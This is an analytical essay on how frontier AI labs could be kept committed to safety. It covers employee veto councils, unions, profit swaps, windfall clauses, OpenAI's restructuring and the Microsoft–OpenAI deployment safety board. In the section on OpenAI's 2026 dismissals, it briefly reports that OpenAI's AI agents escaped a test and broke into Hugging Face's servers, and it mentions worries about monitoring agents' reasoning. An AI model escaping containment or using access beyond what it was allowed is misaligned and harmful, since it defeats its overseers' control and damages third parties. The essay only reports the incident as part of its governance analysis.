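The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* lists smaller changes that labs could make. One is to let employee committees take part in decisions that managers now make alone. Another is to copy Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company that gave its employees shares with ten times the votes of ordinary shares. This would be a large change at Anthropic, where employees' special shares carry votes on only a few matters. But tying votes to shares gives the most votes to the employees with the most money at stake.

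The Collective Intelligence Project also suggests ways to involve people from outside the company. A council of experts and members of the public could advise the lab or hold a seat on its board. An outside organisation could also own a "golden share", which would let it stop the company from violating its mission in specified ways. The group acknowledges that employees may lack the information they need and may not act in the public interest, especially when a few of them stand to make a lot of money.

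### How an employee veto over a release could work

Suppose a lab's charter created a staff council with nine elected members and a veto over the release of any model above a set capability level. Four weeks before a planned release, the lab would have to give the council its test results and safety case. Members could question the people who ran the tests. They could also consult outside experts, as German works councils can when they assess AI.

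If at least five members voted against the release, they would have to name the dangers that worried them and explain what would change their minds. The lab would then not release the model. The managers could fix the problem or take the dispute to a panel with an independent chair, like the German conciliation committee.

Adding a panel would turn the veto into a power to delay, because the managers might win before the panel. Without one, five people could block a useful model indefinitely. A deadline would also help. German works councils have one week to object to a new hire, and the law treats silence as consent. Four weeks might be enough for a model, if the period began only once the council had the full test results.

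Labs could also find ways around a veto. If the veto covered only sales to customers, a lab could still give a dangerous model to its own engineers. A lab could get around a veto that covered only new models by releasing a series of small upgrades, so a sensible rule would measure the total change since the council last gave its approval. The rule would also let managers install urgent security fixes at once and justify them afterwards. German employers can already make an urgent hire over a works council's objection if they go to court within three days.

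The council could prevent a release but not demand one, and it would have no power to block a halt in training.

### How employees have used the power they have

OpenAI's employees had no vote in November 2023, but they forced the company to reverse its board's dismissal of Sam Altman. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, 95% of staff signed a letter demanding that he return and the directors resign. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman was soon back. Brookings' *Researchers United?* attributes this kind of power to the shortage of people who can build frontier models. An AI expert had told the venture capitalist who wrote it that there might be only 100 such people in the world, although the number had since grown.

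The directors had reportedly acted because they believed Altman had misled them, so the letter wasn't a vote on whether a model was safe. Employees may have signed out of loyalty, because they feared the company would collapse, or to protect the value of their shares.

Several employees known for their concern about safety apparently didn't sign, including Jan Leike, although he did call on the board to resign. If the whole staff had elected directors at the time, Altman's supporters could probably have won every seat. More power for employees would have given these dissenters more influence only if they had seats of their own.

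In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They publicly asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but didn't call for an immediate pause. Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so the employees weren't acting against management.

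The signatories also disagreed with each other. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in. The statement stressed that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone, so an employee could sincerely agree with it and still vote to release their own lab's next model while rivals carried on.

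In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, an outside evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. He believes he was fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied.

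OpenAI, however, said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

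In Germany, an employer must give its works council its reasons before dismissing anyone. If the three researchers had been members of such a council, OpenAI would have needed consent from the council or a court to dismiss them without notice. This would have given someone outside management a chance to examine the evidence. The researchers still would have had no right to share secrets with METR, because works council members also have a duty of confidentiality. To do so, safety staff would need a written rule about what they may tell outside evaluators.

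Google DeepMind's British employees are trying to gain a formal say through a union. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) there voted 98% in favour of it seeking recognition (Computer Weekly, *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*). The CWU and another union, Unite, asked management for recognition in May 2026. After talks failed, they applied in November to the Central Arbitration Committee, which handles such disputes in Britain (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). The company said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and had acted in good faith. Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (1 December 2026) that a vote covering 1,200 employees would take place soon.

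The union's supporters are mainly worried about military uses of AI. They want an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. A right to refuse is weaker than a veto, because a colleague may be willing to do the work. But some employees have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve Google's main AI products. If enough researchers joined, a strike would slow capability development directly.

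Informal protest at Google seems to have become less effective. In 2018, after hundreds of employees signed a letter and some resigned, the company decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. A petition with 600 signatures failed to stop a new military deal in 2026, according to Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign*.

Unions already represent some people who work at the labs' offices. In September 2026, about 14,000 security guards at the Californian offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike. But the guards work for security contractors (The News International, *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike*, 2026), so bargaining with their employers gives them no say over AI models.

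AI researchers may not keep their bargaining power for long. Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that they are trying to automate their own work, and will lose their leverage if they succeed. Formal rights might outlast that leverage if employees won them now. But the German rules depend on the number of employees, so a lab that replaced enough of its staff with AI could fall below 2,000 and no longer have to give employees half the seats on its supervisory board.

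### What if a delay costs employees money?

Many lab employees own shares in their company, so delaying a release could make them poorer. Suppose a delay would reduce the share price by 10%, while an accident would halve it. An employee who cared only about money would support the delay if it prevented at least a 20% chance of an accident, because a 20% chance of losing half is an expected loss of 10%. An outside investor would decide the same way, so giving that employee a vote would add nothing to safety.

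Most employees presumably care about other people too. Suppose each would give up $3 million to prevent the accident for other people's sake, on top of what they would give up to protect their shares. The table shows how large the risk would have to be for them to prefer the delay.

| Value of the employee's shares | Smallest risk that justifies the delay |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 15.4% |
| $2 million | 5% |
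| $200,000 | 0.6% |
| None | Any risk |

These figures are invented, but they show why it matters which employees can vote. The richest employee in the table would accept three times as much risk as a colleague with $2 million, although both care equally about other people. The Collective Intelligence Project recommends including testers and support staff as well as elite engineers. If testers and support staff own fewer shares, they would have less reason to oppose a delay, though they might know less about the danger.

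The Brookings article is more optimistic about employees' motives. It argues that they hear more criticism than company leaders do, have less pride invested in past decisions and have less reason to maximise the share price above all else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said he gave up equity so that he would be free to criticise the company. His decision shows that some people will put safety ahead of a large sum of money, but a voting system can't depend on most employees doing the same.

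A lab could reduce the problem by reserving board seats for safety staff, as German boards already do for unions and a senior manager. If all employees voted for these seats, the majority could choose people who favoured quick releases. If only safety staff voted, managers could try to change the result by moving people in or out of the team. To prevent this, either an outside body would need to keep the list of voters or the lab would need to freeze it well before each election.

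Safety representatives would also need protection from dismissal. German law already forbids companies from treating employee directors worse because of their board work, including in their careers. Caputo's proposal would give similar protection to independent safety officials approved by the board. An advantage of elected representatives is that neither managers nor the board would choose them.

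The most direct solution is to pay representatives in a way that doesn't depend on the share price. A lab could buy their shares when they took office and pay them a fixed salary. Some good candidates would refuse to stand because they would miss any later rise in the share price. As the last row of the table suggests, people with nothing to lose from a delay might also block a model over a tiny risk. The independent panel and the duty to give reasons would limit such blocking.

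A fall in returns would change employees' incentives in two opposing ways. If the share price halved, the employee with $2 million would have only $1 million at stake and would support a delay once the risk reached 2.9%, instead of 5%. But employees would also worry more about their jobs. Suppose the delay made this employee 10 percentage points more likely to lose a year's salary of $400,000. The smallest risk that justified the delay would then rise from 2.9% to 4%.

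The German job study suggests this second worry is realistic, since employee directors used their influence to save jobs when their industry was in trouble. A lab that wanted its safety representatives to stay cautious in a slump would have to guarantee their salaries for their whole term and some time afterwards. It would also have to set the money aside at the start, because the lab might be unable to pay by the time they needed it.

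## Can profit-sharing keep labs committed to safety?

When a lab delays a release, both the lab and the employees who own its shares lose money. Dividing profits differently might change that. Rival labs could swap part of their profits, so that each gains less by taking the other's customers. A lab could also share profits with its employees or promise part of its profits to the public.

### A profit swap between two labs

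In the earlier two-lab example, each lab earns $18 billion a year if both are careful. If one skips its safety work, it earns $30 billion and the other earns $4 billion. If each lab gives the other 25% of its profit, two careful labs still earn $18 billion each, because the payments cancel out. A lab that skips its safety work keeps $22.5 billion of its own profit and receives $1 billion from its rival, so it gains $5.5 billion by skipping the work instead of $12 billion.

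The swap doesn't change later payoffs. Once both labs are careless, the payments cancel again and each earns $14 billion a year, $4 billion less than before. The agreement therefore holds if the discount factor is at least 5.5/(5.5 + 4), or 0.579. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Gain from defecting with swap | Yearly loss afterwards | δ needed without swap | δ needed with swap |
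|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady market | 5.5 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.579 |
| Permanent slump | 3.5 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| Last good year before a permanent slump | 5.5 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.846 |

A lab with a discount factor of 0.75 comfortably keeps the agreement in the steady market but breaks it once the slump begins, because it then gains $3.5 billion immediately and gives up future profits worth only $3 billion today. The swap is more useful for the company whose investors require a 10% return, because it stops that company from defecting in the last good year.

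A larger profit swap could also keep the impatient lab committed. Exchanging 29% would be enough during the slump, and 35% in the last good year. At 50%, each lab receives half of their combined profit and neither gains by cheating, but the two are then close to being one company.

Even a 50% profit swap can't help in a market so small that two careful labs earn less than two careless ones. Both labs would skip the safety work, because the swap gives each a reason to care about its rival's profit but not about harm to the public.

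The calculation also assumes that a defector keeps paying. If it could cancel the swap on the day it cheated, its gain would return to $12 billion. Exchanging shares would be safer than promising yearly payments, because a lab can't easily take back shares it has issued.

### What a swap would cost

Customers would probably pay more if labs swapped shares of their profits. Suppose two labs each have 100 customers and make $10 profit from each. If one lab cuts its price by $1 and wins 15 customers from the other, its profit rises from $1,000 to $1,035, while its rival's falls by $150. Without a swap, the price cut is worth making. If each lab gives the other 25% of its profit, the lab that cuts its price keeps about $26 of the extra $35 but receives $37.50 less from its rival, so it leaves its price alone. Competition law might forbid the arrangement because it discourages price cuts.

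Managers might also work less hard. The labs share the cost of a project as well as its profit, so the swap doesn't discourage spending that brings new customers into the market. But the labs don't deduct managers' personal sacrifices, such as lost weekends, from the profit they share, and part of the reward for those sacrifices now goes to the rival. Some of the lost effort would have gone into building stronger models sooner, and supporters of pacing might not mind losing that part.

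The labs would also have to agree on how to measure profit. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, but a profit of roughly $2.5 billion before stock-based pay and its charges for matching employees' donations. Under a 25% swap, it would have owed its rival nothing based on the operating loss, but about $640 million based on the adjusted profit. A lab could also reduce its payments by spending more on training its next model, which a safety agreement should not encourage.

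### Who already owns part of a rival?

Google comes closest to profit-sharing between labs, because it develops frontier models and also owns part of Anthropic. After Anthropic's share sale, Google held 13.7% of the company and Amazon 14.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon could reach 23.8% by converting all its notes into shares, but chose not to waive a limit on its ownership. Microsoft got 27% of OpenAI in the October 2025 restructuring, Fortune (2025) reported, and also receives part of OpenAI's revenue.

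Some companies have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the public one, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia had already invested in OpenAI's $122 billion funding round, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*.

Google's stake lets it gain when Anthropic does well, but Anthropic receives no share of Google's profits. In the two-lab example, a one-way stake of 13.7% lowers the discount factor the owner needs from 0.75 to 0.69. The other lab still needs 0.75, because it gives up the same fraction of its profit whether it cheats or not. If both labs are equally patient, the agreement is no more stable than it would be without the stake.

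Investors in these labs also gain mostly from rising valuations. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, including $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after a funding round. If a fast release drives up stock prices, investors profit from the lab's haste. Nvidia also sells chips to the labs it invests in, so it has another reason to want them to expand.

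In *The “Safety” Cartel*, aicentral argues that these stakes align the companies' incentives without any explicit agreement. The stakes probably do give the companies a common interest in high AI valuations. That interest could favour caution after a serious accident, but it usually favours growth.

The reported terms of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft stakes include no duty to support safety. Amazon has neither a board seat nor an observer at Anthropic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. It has agreed to provide up to $15 billion of financing in $5 billion installments, each released when Anthropic reaches a computing-capacity milestone. An investor could tie financing to safety milestones in the same way. Microsoft's deal with OpenAI involves an independent panel, which verifies that a model is AGI rather than that it is safe.

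The OpenAI Foundation is an exception because it owns 26% of OpenAI and can also veto new models, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported. The veto comes from the foundation's special governance rights, not its shares, so another investor could buy 26% without gaining a veto.

Persuading ordinary investors to accept a safety role might be difficult. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* reports that deals that give the investor no control have historically avoided formal merger review. An investor that gained a say over releases might lose that advantage. Investors can also leave. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon and Google can sell their Anthropic shares, which become ordinary voting shares when an unrelated buyer acquires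 them. If Google sold in a slump because it needed cash or had lost faith in AI, it would also lose its reason to care about Anthropic's profits.

### Sharing with employees

Frontier labs already share their success with staff, mainly through company stock. Khaleej Times expected Anthropic's share sale to create thousands of paper millionaires. A yearly share of profit would be easier for employees to spend, but it would also reward the lab's financial success. If a lab divided 25% of its profit equally among 5,300 people, about as many as Anthropic employs, a delay that cost the lab $1 billion in profit would cost each of them about $47,000. Employees would have a reason to oppose the delay unless the scheme also paid them for meeting safety goals.

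Profit-sharing could still help a lab keep its safety staff in a slump, because pay would fall with profit and the lab would have less need to lay people off. It is less clear whether employees would accept this for long. Israel's kibbutzim, communities whose members traditionally shared income equally, are a hard test of whether sharing lasts, because their highest-earning members could earn more elsewhere.

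In *The Limits of Equality* (2008), the economist Ran Abramitzky examined why productive members stayed in kibbutzim. One reason was that kibbutz property was jointly owned, and anyone who left lost their share. In the 1980s, a debt crisis reduced the wealth that had kept productive members in many kibbutzim. Abramitzky found that kibbutzim hit harder by the crisis moved further away from equal sharing, while richer ones were more likely to keep it.

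Unvested shares give a lab's employees much less reason to stay once the share price has collapsed. If the lab's best safety researchers have offers from elsewhere, equal profit-sharing could drive them out just when it was supposed to protect their team.

Companies owned by their workers have a better record. Gabriel Burdín (2014) compared worker-managed firms in Uruguay with conventional ones between 1997 and 2009, a period that included a severe banking crisis. The worker-managed firms had a 29% lower risk of closing, after allowing for differences such as industry. In Italy, John Pencavel and colleagues (2006) found that wages changed more and employment changed less at worker co-operatives than at other firms. Members seem to accept lower pay in bad years to save their jobs. But people who start or join a co-operative may be unusually willing to make sacrifices, and most of these firms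 needed far less capital than a frontier lab.

Fagor's failure shows how profit-sharing can end. Fagor made household appliances and belonged to Mondragon, a Basque group of worker co-operatives that support one another with part of their profits. Its sales collapsed after Spain's housing boom ended in 2008. Fagor's members took pay cuts, and the other co-operatives covered its losses for several years. In 2013 the other co-operatives refused to put in more money, and Fagor went bankrupt. Mondragon then found work for many Fagor members at its other co-operatives.

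A profit swap would help a struggling lab much as Mondragon helped its struggling members. If one lab's profit fell to $4 billion while its rival earned $18 billion, a 25% swap would raise the first lab's profit to $7.5 billion. The rival would be paying $3.5 billion a year to support a competitor, and might not do so for long. Mondragon's members had more reason to be patient with each other because they had worked together for decades.

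### A promise to give away extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise some of their future profits to the public while those profits are still unlikely. The companies would pay only if they became extraordinarily rich. The amount would depend on their profit as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

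| Part of the firm's profit, as a share of gross world product | Portion the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a firm that makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion. The firm pays nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2,412 billion and 20% on the remaining $2,320 billion. This comes to about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit.

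Signing a pledge to share windfall profits costs a lab little in advance because the profits may never come. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost at about $650 million in present value for a firm with a 1% chance of those profits, using a 10% discount rate. Recalculating from the same assumptions seems to give about $1.1 billion, which is still small compared with the sum promised. They argue that American company law would allow the pledge, since courts judge a corporate gift by what directors could expect when they made it. But if signing costs a lab little, it is also weak evidence of the lab's commitment.

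The money could pay to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI, for example, and unlike most taxes it could easily cross borders. But it wouldn't fund safety work during a slump. World output is now above $100 trillion a year, so a lab would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $100 billion. In the two-lab example, even the defector earns only $30 billion, so the clause doesn't affect its decision to cheat.

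A windfall clause is better suited to a race for an enormous prize. In Gan's model, racing labs take more risks if their ordinary business shrinks while the prize stays the same. A clause that shrinks the prize but not their ordinary business encourages them to take fewer risks.

### Would labs sign, and would they stay?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added a profit-sharing promise to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is its lead divided by its enmity (how much it minds losing), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the winner has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster.

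The winner now gives away a share τ of the prize. Teams care about where it goes, so Bova and colleagues introduce "donation enmity", here called *d*. It is 0 if a team values the donation as much as winning the money itself, and 1 if it considers the donation as bad as a disaster. The clause reduces enmity from *e* to

*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*).

If the winner gives away half the prize and *d* is 0.4, enmity falls from 0.5 to about 0.31, and the chance of a disaster falls from 40% to 4%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.77 and the loser's from 0.30 to 0.53, because the extra safety is worth more to them than the money given away.

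The percentages in O'Keefe and colleagues' profit-sharing brackets are too small to keep labs committed to safety. The firm in their 2060 example gives away just under 10% of its profit, which in the same race would reduce the chance of a disaster only from 40% to 36%.

No team wants to be the only one to sign, so in the model the clause takes effect only if every competitor joins. In Bova and colleagues' main example, two teams that don't yet know who will lead are willing to pledge the entire prize if *d* is at most about 0.4. When there are more competitors, or they are closer in ability, teams accept clauses they like even less, because racing without one is more dangerous. Real labs might find unanimity hard to reach, because a single refusal, perhaps by a lab in another country, would cancel the clause for everyone.

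Bova and colleagues also conclude that teams would rarely want to leave after learning who was ahead. This seems too optimistic. They show that the teams could usually find *some* clause acceptable at that point, but it may not be the one the teams signed. If the teams had pledged everything and *d* were 0.4, the leader would get a payoff of 0.6 by staying. Without the clause, it would get more than 0.6 whenever its lead was above 0.3, which happens 72% of the time in the researchers' main example.

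Most of those departures would be harmless. In 56% of races, the leader is so far ahead that it takes every precaution anyway and leaves only to avoid sharing its profits. In the other 16%, its departure would bring back some risk of disaster. Bova and colleagues suggest that renegotiation could help, since a leader might accept a smaller pledge that still kept the race safe. Otherwise, someone would have to enforce the pledge against a company that had just become one of the richest in history and that, they acknowledge, might be able to disrupt legal proceedings.

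### What became of OpenAI's profit cap

The for-profit company that OpenAI created in March 2019 originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the non-profit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees also signed agreements that OpenAI's charter came before their returns, and only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts.

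OpenAI negotiated the limits for later investors one by one. Altman said in 2021 that new limits were in single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Press reports in 2023 said the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. At that rate it would double in about four years, so investors could avoid the limit by waiting.

In May 2025, while investors were eager, OpenAI announced that it would drop its profit caps altogether. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), Altman said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many. He also wrote that serving everyone would require hundreds of billions of dollars and perhaps eventually trillions. This need for money is probably the better explanation. More competitors make an enormous profit for any one company less likely, but that should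 also make a cap on such profits less costly to investors.

OpenAI's non-profit received 26% of the company in ordinary stock, then worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger thezvi argued that the non-profit had given up a claim worth hundreds of billions of dollars more than what it received.

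Whether the old profit caps or the new equity stake is better for the non-profit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps added up to $300 billion. If the company eventually paid out $200 billion, the non-profit would have received nothing under the caps, but a 26% stake would bring it $52 billion. If the company paid out $3 trillion, the non-profit would have received $2.7 trillion under the caps, compared with $780 billion from its stake plus whatever the warrant added. The stake is therefore more useful for funding safety unless OpenAI is extraordinarily successful, and Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, emphasised that it gives the non-profit major resources before AGI arrives. But the stake also makes the non-profit poorer when the share price falls and richer when OpenAI grows faster.

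The public might get a more direct share through government ownership. In June 2026, OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake with the Trump administration, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. A government that owned part of a lab could spend its gains on safety, but it would also lose money whenever its own regulators delayed a release.

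### A fee on joint projects

Labs could also fund safety research from what they gain by working together. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a broker that finds labs with something useful to exchange, such as data, computing power or research findings. The labs pay a fee for each project, and the broker spends it on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. "Pigouvian" refers to the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities according to the harm they do to others. Here the harm is that joint projects speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe.

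The labs take part voluntarily, so the fee has to be lower than both their gain from the project and the cost of arranging it themselves. Kapelko expects large labs to meet these conditions easily. He proves that, under his assumptions, the fund eventually eliminates what he calls the "Suicide Region", in which labs race to deploy AI even though they expect to lose by doing so.

The fee may be much harder to afford than Kapelko suggests. Suppose two labs are worth $1 trillion each, and a project raises their combined value by 1%, or $20 billion. If their value normally grows by 20% a year, the project counts under his formula as bringing deployment forward by about five weeks. If a year's delay would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by 7.5 percentage points, those five weeks add about 0.75 points to that chance, and the correct fee is 0.75% of the damage a catastrophe would do.

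| Damage from a catastrophe | Fee | Do the labs take part? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $7.5 billion | Yes |
| $2 trillion | $15 billion | Yes |
| $10 trillion | $75 billion | No |

A smaller project wouldn't help, because the gain and the fee shrink together. With these numbers, each lab must be worth at least 37.5% of the damage for any project to go ahead. A disaster that ruined the world economy would cost far more than $10 trillion, so a fee that reflected the full risk would stop the projects. That would prevent them from doing harm, but it would leave the fund with no money for research. A lower fee would raise money by allowing projects that add more danger than the labs pay for.

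Labs that had met through the broker could also make their next deal without it. Kapelko proposes excluding cheats from future projects, but this deters a lab only if it is patient and expects many more projects.

He is more cautious about how the broker spends the money, because some alignment research also makes models more capable. He proves that if too much of the fund has this effect, a bigger fund can't make safety catch up. In a stricter version of the model, even a small spillover into capability makes a large enough fund counterproductive. He would therefore pay only for projects whose results have little connection with general capability, but he acknowledges that researchers have no accepted test for this in interpretability, the study of how models work inside.

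A slump would make the fee harder to pay. If the two labs lost half their value, the same project would bring them $10 billion instead of $20 billion. A catastrophe would do as much damage as before, so assuming damage of $2 trillion, the fee would still be $15 billion. The labs would turn the project down, and the broker would have nothing to spend on safety.

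## What say do deployers, cloud partners and investors have?

Labs need other firms to finance them, host their models and buy what they build, and any of these firms could ask for a say over safety in return. Microsoft has played all three roles for OpenAI. It has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, rents computing power to the company, and builds OpenAI's models into its own products. The two companies have probably come closer than any other pair to deciding on releases together.

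### The Deployment Safety Board

The joint Deployment Safety Board's procedures date from 2021. As Microsoft explained in a 2023 paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, it and OpenAI agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release. Staff recorded in detail the model's risks, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The companies used this process for several models, including GPT-4. In its own review, Microsoft then tested the model as part of a finished product.

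Microsoft's description of the process covers the evidence but not who sat on the board, how members voted or what happened if the companies disagreed. These details determine how much power the board had. For example, either company could block a release if each held half the votes and a release needed a majority, but not if the board only gave advice.

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said in a 2024 New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald that the board rarely seemed to slow anything down. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said he was told that the board hadn't approved the test. By his account, the board learned of it through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

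Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, disputed this at the time. He said the Indian tests used no OpenAI models, and that a predecessor to the safety board had approved the first GPT-4 product in early 2023. Microsoft had earlier told Semafor that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", but this doesn't establish which model it was testing two years later. Shaw's mention of a predecessor is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 paper, which dated the joint board's procedures to 2021. Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him.

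The joint board seems to have withheld approval at times. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, recounts that in winter 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that it had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified to a similar problem: Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board's review. Harrison Dupré calls it an internal board, so it may not have been the joint one.

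A joint board can't stop a release it doesn't know about. One remedy would be to make the board's written approval a technical condition of launch, so that the cloud servers won't run a new model for customers without it. But in Kokotajlo's account, Microsoft ran the servers and was also the company that went ahead without approval. Giving a deployer a seat on the board doesn't help if the deployer is the one rushing to release the model.

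### What Microsoft's money buys

Microsoft has had little say over OpenAI as a company. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 that when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he repeatedly asked directors for details and got no meaningful explanation (Republic World, *'Amateur City': Nadella Blasts OpenAI Board*). He denied pressing for Altman's return. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals*, reported that the larger board OpenAI was then planning would have no seats for Microsoft or other investors.

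OpenAI's investors got information, but the company's own safety committee kept the power to hold back a model. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 OpenAI promised its partners and investors regular meetings, partly about safety and security. The committee's head, Zico Kolter, declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether the committee had ever needed to halt a release.

The companies loosened their partnership further in April 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* describe these changes:

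| Term | Before | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI sells its models | Mainly on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | On any cloud, but on Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to the models | Exclusive, and at risk if OpenAI built AGI | Non-exclusive, through 2032, with or without AGI |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20% of revenue until 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of what it earned selling OpenAI's models on Azure | None |

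The two accounts differ on whether the cap applies each year or to the total. *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported in July that the companies had revised the deal again, but they had already announced the main change it describes, the end of exclusivity, in April.

Under terms that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025, an independent panel would have checked any claim by OpenAI that it had built AGI. The check was important because Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to announce it early and Microsoft a reason to deny it. The April revision dropped the AGI clause and, with it, the panel's main purpose. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". A clause that let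 a panel suspend sales on safety grounds would create similar uncertainty, and partners might bargain it away just as quickly.

Microsoft has also lost some indirect influence. While it was OpenAI's exclusive host, it could in principle have refused to run a model it considered unsafe, but OpenAI can now take such a model to another cloud. OpenAI said it would stop sharing frontier research beyond what Microsoft needs to sell the products, so Microsoft's engineers will probably know less about how each new model works.

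Microsoft has a large financial interest in OpenAI's growth. A Microsoft executive testified that the company had earned nearly $9.5 billion in revenue from the partnership by March 2025. In the year to June 2026 alone, it recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI, including its revenue share (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). At the end of that year, OpenAI still had $6 billion in unpaid bills from Microsoft.

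A share of revenue creates different safety incentives from a share of profit. If OpenAI spends an extra $1 billion on testing without delaying anything, Microsoft still receives the same amount from its revenue share. But if a delay costs OpenAI $5 billion in sales, Microsoft receives $1 billion less, unless OpenAI has already reached the cap. The revenue share therefore gives Microsoft more reason to object to safety work that causes delays than to safety work that only adds expense.

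The revenue share would also burden OpenAI in a slump, because the company owes it even when losing money. Suppose its revenue fell to $20 billion and its other costs were $22 billion. The $4 billion payment would triple its loss, from $2 billion to $6 billion, while it was deciding whether it could afford its safety team.

### Why a lab may invest too little in its customers' safety

Few deployers own part of a lab or have direct access to its chief executive, but they can still affect its safety spending through what they are willing to pay. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one lab selling to several competing deployers, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation, while the lab suffers no direct loss.

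The model has four steps:

1. The lab chooses how much to invest in safety, for example by collecting training data that teaches the model not to give legal advice.
2. Each agency bargains with the lab over its fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add to its own version.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

An agency's cost per sale is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *N* is the amount of useful safety data behind its chatbot, *b* measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly extra data prevents them. The lab's data helps every agency at once, but it is less relevant to travel than an agency's own data, so *n* units of it count as only *n*^ρ units, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, 1,600 units from the lab count as 40 of the agency's.

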